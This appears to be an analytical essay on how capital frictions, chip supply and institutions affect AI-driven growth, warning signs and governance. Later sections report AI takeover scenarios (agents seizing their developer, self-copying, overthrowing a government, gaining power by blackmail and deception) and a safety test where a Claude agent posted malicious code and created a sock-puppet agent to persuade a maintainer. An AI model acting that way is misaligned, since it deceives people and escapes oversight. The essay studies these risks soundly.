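How far this limits an intelligence explosion depends on how well research work can replace experiments. Suppose AI does 100 times as much research work as people do now, while the computing available for experiments doubles. If the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of the product of research work and computing, it rises about 14-fold. If every new idea needs a fixed amount of computing to test, it only doubles. Better researchers can design smaller experiments and drop bad ideas sooner, so the true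 speedup is probably between these two figures, but nobody has good evidence of where.

Kaplan's figures do not settle this, because a company may run thousands of experiments before it finds an algorithm that makes the final training run cheap. Kaplan still describes computing as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Because chip plants take so long to build, an intelligence explosion in the late 2020s would have to rely mostly on chips from today's factories. That looks possible if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year. Sustaining the intelligence explosion for much longer would probably require new chip plants and power stations. Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to provide these later and so speed up AI research.

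Capital frictions are a much weaker reason to expect slow progress in AI capability than to expect slow growth in output. They could even widen the gap between the two if, for example, AI could design a better factory in a day but construction still took a year.

### The case for slower growth

Daron Acemoglu forecasts that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He multiplies the estimated share of the economy's tasks, weighted by value, for which firms will profitably use AI (about 4.6%) by the average cost saving on those tasks (14.4%). The logic is sound for small changes, because a firm that saves 14% on a twentieth of its costs cannot become much more productive.

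Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. Replacing his 4.6% with Korinek and colleagues' mid-2026 figure of 14% raises his result to about 2%, and AI that can finish a day's work by itself should save more per task than the tools he considered. His method is also an approximation for small changes, so it cannot describe an economy in which AI does nearly everything.

Charles Jones's argument about weak links still applies when AI does most tasks perfectly. Many tasks depend on each other, so the slowest ones hold back the rest. For example, a drug company that could invent a medicine in an afternoon would still have to test it on patients.

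GATE combines labour across tasks using a parameter, ρ (rho), which is more negative the more strongly tasks depend on each other. The table, calculated from GATE's equations, shows how much the economy's effective labour rises if AI can do some tasks in unlimited amounts and people do all the others.

| Tasks AI does | ρ = −0.65, workers stay put | ρ = −0.65, workers move | ρ = −5, workers stay put | ρ = −5, workers move |
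|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 2.9 times | 5.8 times | 1.1 times | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 35 times | 345 times | 1.6 times | 16 times |

Epoch AI sets ρ to −0.65 by default and treats −5 as the extreme. With ρ at −5 and no workers changing jobs, automating 90% of tasks raises effective labour by only 60%. With ρ at its default and workers moving freely between jobs, the same automation raises effective labour 345-fold. In every case, output would rise less than effective labour unless capital grew as well.

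Potlogea and Ho found that growth usually still increased greatly even with bottlenecks much stronger than the default. Their result is useful but not decisive, because the default is based on studies of how easily one input could replace another in the past economy. Those studies are a poor guide to the last few tasks that AI cannot do. Jones's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt explosive growth before full automation, but it does not apply once machines can do every task needed for production.

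Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept more of the case for rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects, and they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

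So far, the experience of older factories and large companies mostly supports them. But if new companies designed around AI can grow quickly, old firms' trouble reorganising would delay the transformation without slowing growth afterwards.

### Doubts about automation and doubts about capital

Acemoglu and Jones forecast slow growth mainly because they doubt that AI will do enough of the work. Their forecasts would hardly change even if builders could put up a power station in a week. Someone who expects full automation but thinks factories will take years to build may also forecast slow growth for the next decade, but would expect very fast growth after that.

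Prices and orders can help show which doubt is better founded. If AI works but capital is scarce, buyers should face high prices and long queues, and the owners of the few machines available should make large profits. If the technology is not good enough, manufacturers should struggle to sell machines for ordinary work. If organisations are the problem, firms should buy and use AI without earning much more.

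All three patterns are visible now in different parts of the economy. Data centres are short of capital, as the long queue for gas turbines shows. Humanoid robots are not yet good enough, since few do factory work. Large companies outside technology look more like the third case, because adopting AI has not clearly raised their revenue per employee.

*Explosive growth from AI automation*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, answers both kinds of doubt. It gives three reasons why growth might become ten times faster. First, AI workers could restore increasing returns. Doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output with existing methods, but if some of the workers are researchers, they also improve the methods, so output more than doubles. Second, the AI workforce could grow much faster than the human population. Third, automating many tasks quickly would cause a large one-off jump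 in output.

Capital frictions mostly slow the one-off jump in output from automation. If automation eventually raises output fivefold, growth averages 38% a year when the change takes five years and 8% when it takes 20. The other two reasons to expect faster growth concern how fast an economy can keep growing once AI does the work, so a slower transition does not refute them.

### Recent forecasts

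Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, after AI's rapid progress in mathematics, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Yet Erdil started the GATE project and argued that explosive growth is plausible, which shows that a person can expect AI to transform growth without expecting it soon.

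Adding the delay for physical capital to these forecasts gives a rough idea of when industry might change. If robots could do nearly all industrial work by 2030, energy output would first double in about 2035–2037. If they couldn't until 2040, the first doubling would come in about 2045–2047. The first estimate is probably too early even if Patel is right, because AI could match every expert before engineers had built robots good enough for factory work.

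The two starting dates are ten years apart, which is longer than the whole delay from capital frictions. The arrival date of full automation therefore matters most for predicting the decade in which industry changes. Capital frictions matter more for predicting the years just after full automation arrives.

### When each friction matters

Most frictions have their largest effect while the new industries are still small. The table uses the estimates from earlier sections and includes tasks that AI cannot do, for comparison.

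| Friction | Delays the start? | Slows the first years? | Lowers the long-run rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal adjustment costs | No | Yes, most in the fastest-growing industries | Yes, lengthening the doubling time from 1.2 years to 1.5–2.1 |
| Shortages of machines and specialists | Slightly | Yes, strongly | Little, once suppliers have grown |
| Waiting for better technology or clearer demand | Yes | Yes | Little, if machines are easy to reuse |
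| Planning and permits | Yes, by a year or more for new kinds of plant | Slightly | Little, if companies plan ahead |
| Construction time | Yes, by one to two years | Yes | Yes, by more the faster the economy could otherwise grow |
| Lead times for chip plants | No | Yes, if each robot needs a lot of computing | Little, if companies build ahead of demand |
| Too few factories that make capital goods | No | Yes, the main reason the first doubling takes years | No |
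| Reorganising firms | Yes, by one to three years for office work and five or more for dangerous work | Yes, mainly in older firms | Little, if new firms can replace old ones |
| Tasks that AI cannot do | Yes | Yes | Yes, and they could prevent explosive growth altogether |

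## How much warning slow industrial change would give

If factories and power stations take years to build, people should have years to prepare for AI. But this is true only of changes that need new factories and power stations. Two intervals are easy to confuse:

- The capability warning runs from the first clear signs that highly capable AI is coming until somebody builds it.
- The embedding delay runs from then until production widely depends on it.

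Suppose signs that AI would be able to do any job became clear in 2026, AI could do so by 2030, and most production depended on it by 2038. People would have four years before the AI existed (the capability warning) and another eight before most production depended on it (the embedding delay). If power stations took twice as long to build, the embedding delay might grow to 12 years, but the capability warning would still be four. Companies can improve AI with better algorithms on chips they already own, so capital frictions need not lengthen the capability warning much.

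### Why economic growth is a late signal

Suppose automated factories produce 0.1% of a country's output, and that this amount doubles every year. They would add 0.1 percentage points to economic growth in the first year, 0.4 in the third and 1.6 in the fifth. Growth often varies by a point or two for ordinary reasons, so economists might not notice the change until the fifth year. Automated production would be as large as the whole original economy after ten years, so a government that waited for the growth figures would have used up half of that time.

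Statistics could hide the change for even longer, because measured productivity may fall while firms reorganise and imported equipment adds nothing to GDP.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, went further. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that what matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this point and faster growth, but each would follow after its own delay. He thinks the point of no return will probably come first, for several reasons:

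- To speed up the world economy, companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established rivals. Taking political power may need fewer steps.
- The first very capable AI may be expensive. A system that costs $1 million a day could not replace ordinary workers, but it could direct a political faction.
- Rival governments might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it.
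- A dangerous AI might only have to neutralise its opponents, for example by convincing officials that a flawed safety method works.

Kokotajlo also gives the historical example of European states, which by 1700 ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although world economic growth did not really pick up until about 1850. He admits the comparison is loose. World output also doesn't show what happens in the leading countries, and in a later discussion Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure.

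Paul Christiano, who proposed the output test for a slow takeoff, was not convinced. According to Kokotajlo, he still expected growth to speed up first, because companies can develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier ones and so could get one version into wide use before a much better one arrived.

A better reply is that profits and investment should rise before AI becomes transformative, even if GDP does not. Companies will pay for AI that does some valuable work, and investors will build data centres because they expect it to do more, as in the current boom. Kokotajlo's argument is compatible with this. In one of his scenarios, profitable uses of weaker AI alarm everyone years before annual GDP growth jumps from 3% to 300%.

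Investment is therefore a much earlier sign than GDP, but it is a poor guide to how many years remain. Investors may be wrong about AI, and a company that uses its best model only for its own research could make large advances before they show up in its profits.

### Harms that do not have to wait for factories

How much protection the embedding delay gives depends on how much new capital a harm requires.

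| Harm | New capital needed | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Almost none | Security teams and software updates |
| Persuasion and fraud | Almost none | Distrust and identity checks |
| Misuse of existing power grids or weapons | Little | Manual controls and equipment kept offline |
| Replacement of office workers | Data centres | Computing supply and reorganisation |
| Automated armies | Weapons factories, robots and energy | Years of production |
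| Replacement of manual workers | Hundreds of millions of robots | Parts, factories and power |

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest network in every completed run (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). That network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed to break into it every time.

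The result does not mean that anyone can use these models to break into a real company, because the institute switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). But GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took just over five hours and about $50 of computing, so cost would deter few attackers.

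The institute also measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its previous estimate of eight months. Newer models have since exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length would grow about 34-fold in the two years that a typical American data centre takes to open.

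Keeping a dangerous model private may delay the spread of its abilities by only a few months. The Decoder reports in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* that models anyone can download trail the best private ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. The AI Security Institute cautions that downloadable models may not match the most recent advances as quickly.

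Persuasion also needs little capital. Christiano described a safety test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the agent then created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and tried to convince the code's maintainer that the request was reasonable.

Automated armies, by contrast, would first need automated factories, so the embedding delay gives real protection against them. Binder points out that a country with such factories would need no defence workers and ever fewer soldiers, and could produce more weapons than a much more populous rival.

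### Would a takeover need robots?

In November 2026, Christiano warned an audience in Toronto of a high risk that AI will take over within three years. He put the chance at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible, Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that people are as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military.

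In an interview that Patel published as *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a takeover within a year at about 10%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He also argued that people might be unable to control a system even if its developers had trained it entirely inside a data centre.

*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises how this could happen, in a scenario that requires no new factories. A large group of AI agents gains control of the company that developed them and copies itself onto outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government.

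The number of chips would limit the scenario for a while. If the AI chips of late 2025 could do the work of about 240 million people, as estimated earlier, two billion copies working at human speed would need about eight times as much computing. But if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, the same chips could run two billion copies after a little over a year of progress.

The last step, overthrowing a government, is the most doubtful. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that an AI would have to seize existing weapons, build its own, or persuade armed forces not to fight. Steckler once commanded a US Army company with about $400 million of equipment, and says that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they controlled the whole internet and the power grid. Most military equipment is offline and needs people to operate it, and armed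 forces replace it slowly. For example, the US Defense Department used floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

Kaveh (2026) makes a similar argument about extinction in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, on the grounds that moving enough material to build a machine civilisation would take a long time.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI could build an army or do without humanity within three years. They are weaker reasons to doubt that it could take power through blackmail and deception. People who stage a coup usually succeed by getting soldiers to obey them or stay in their barracks, and rarely need to make more weapons than the government. An AI that took power before robots could run power stations would depend on human workers. That would give the workers some leverage, but new regimes usually manage to keep the existing staff at work.

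Christiano's warning therefore does not depend on physical embedding, unless force is the only way AI could take power. Capital frictions make some kinds of takeover much less likely in the next three years, but they are a weak reason to dismiss the warning altogether.

### How quickly people can come to depend on software

Personal agents, which use a person's accounts to do everyday tasks, spread quickly in 2026. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* reports that Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half. At that rate, Meta signed up 50,000 people about every five and a half hours, while robot makers expect to take all of 2026 to ship 50,000 humanoids.

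OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, in September and on December 2 opened them to customers paying $20 a month, as *Fortune* reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Both companies could grow this fast because customers already had phones, email and bank accounts.

A company becomes dependent on an AI agent when it dismisses the staff who used to do the work, or when nobody remembers how to do it. Opening an account doesn't create this dependence, and someone who lets an agent order groceries can easily go back to doing it themselves. Dependence can develop gradually and without any construction, so governments may find it harder to notice than a new robot factory.

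### Signs of an industrial expansion

Physical expansion should leave more evidence. The table lists five signs that would probably appear before a large rise in output.

| Sign | What it would show | How early | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for turbines and machine tools | Companies are paying to expand power and factories | One to five years before new plants open | Buyers may order too much, then cancel |
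| Equipment lead times | Demand is outgrowing supply | One to five years before new plants open | Strikes and export bans also cause delays |
| q of machinery and robot makers | Investors expect new capital to be very profitable | Possibly before companies order anything | Market power or a bubble can raise share prices |
| Robot output | Manufacturers can make machines that replace manual workers | A few years before wide automation | Buyers may want robots for research or shows |
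| Share of investment going to makers of capital goods | The economy is preparing to build more factories | Early in the expansion, although official data come late | Subsidies can raise it, and imports can hide it |

Binder expects investors to start by outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers. The prices of physical goods would rise at first, idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. Voters could easily mistake the start of full automation for an ordinary manufacturing revival.

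As of late 2026, these signs do not yet suggest an economy-wide expansion. The queue for turbines is long, but American factory construction is shrinking and few humanoid robots go to factories. Large orders for machine tools and robot parts from companies outside the data-centre business would be much stronger evidence of one.

Robots should become more capable before their output rises. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil expects AI to be able to control robots doing simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed by next year. If robots could do a wide range of factory jobs that well, governments would probably have a few years before manufacturers could make millions of them.

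### What long-term interest rates could show

Interest rates might give an even earlier warning. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to die. Lenders would therefore demand more interest. In the simplest version of the theory,

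r = ρ + ηg + m

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption, and m is the yearly risk of extinction. As in the Ramsey model, ρ is the discount rate and η is how quickly extra consumption loses value. If ρ is 1%, η is 1.35 and there is no extinction risk, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3.7%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues count as transformative, gives 41.5%.

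Long-term rates would rise much less if investors were unsure. Suppose they think there is a chance p that, in 30 years, everyone will be either dead or so rich that an extra dollar is worth almost nothing to them. A bond that pays out in 30 years then loses a fraction p of its price, and its yearly yield rises by −ln(1 − p)/30.

| Chance of transformation within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real interest rate |
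|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 25% | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

This simplified calculation suggests that the signal would be hard to see until investors thought transformation was fairly likely. Interest rates also move for other reasons. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by more than three percentage points between late 2021 and late 2023, largely because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation.

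In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong. The table is also consistent with investors having thought transformation had a modest chance.

Some evidence supports the basic theory. Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates have tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. But none of these countries has grown anywhere near 30% a year.

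Bond yields have fallen around major AI releases, which seems to contradict the theory. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) found that the fall lasted for weeks across 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025, and came mainly with releases that forecasters took as good news about AI progress.

The releases may have made investors less optimistic about growth, but Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, doubt that this is the full explanation. Investors may also have wanted safer assets. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If people expected AI to produce costly treatments that greatly extend life, for example, they might save more now to pay for them.

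Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, predicts a large rise in interest rates for a different reason. If people's share of future AI labour depends on how wealthy they are when it arrives, they will compete to accumulate wealth beforehand. In the model, this competition raises rates to 10–16% well before any breakthrough, even as the return on productive capital falls.

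Long-term interest rates are a poor warning by themselves, because plausible theories disagree even about whether they would rise or fall ahead of a rapid transformation. A large rise without higher inflation or government borrowing would deserve attention, but low rates are little reassurance.

Share prices, and therefore q, have a similar problem. With η at 1.35, each extra percentage point of expected growth raises interest rates by 1.35 percentage points. If a company's profits grow only as fast as the economy, the higher interest rate outweighs the faster growth, and its shares lose value. Fear of extinction would lower share prices too.

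### Would governments and companies use the time?

If industry took several years to put new equipment to use, governments would have time to pass laws. The European Union took a little over three years from proposing its AI Act in April 2021 to bringing it into force in August 2024, and gave companies longer to comply with many of the rules. Energy output would probably take five to seven years to double once robots could do nearly all industrial work, so a similar law could take effect while automated production was still fairly small.

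Governments could learn from the first automated factories. If robots turned out to be unsafe or easy to hack, engineers could fix a few thousand of them much more cheaply than 100 million. Companies could still return to human workers while enough people had the necessary skills. Governments could also slow an expansion by restricting sales of turbines, precise gears and advanced chip-making machines.

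But the delay is useful only if people survive the capability warning with their institutions intact, and that warning could be short. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano doubts risk assessment and governance are mature enough for people to notice in time if development goes wrong.

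Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. If they slow down later without better security, a rival country could steal their methods and race ahead. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks fixing security would take at least months, and possibly six to 12. If superintelligence could arrive within a year, companies would have to start that work before they knew whether they needed it.

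Competition between countries could also shorten the embedding delay. If economies doubled every year, a country two years ahead would produce four times as much as its rival, so governments would be tempted to waive permits and postpone safety tests. They could also order plants to run day and night, which would bring the first doubling of energy output closer. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to develop AI but win the race to build industry with it. A democracy that feared this might treat its own safety rules as a military weakness.

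Governments would be less likely to waste the delay if they agreed on their response in advance. For example, a law could require stricter testing once a country had a million working robots, so that ministers would not have to recognise the danger during a boom. Rival countries would need similar laws and a way to check each other's robot counts. Robot factories are easier to inspect than algorithms, so such an agreement might work for industry even if countries could not reach one on AI research.
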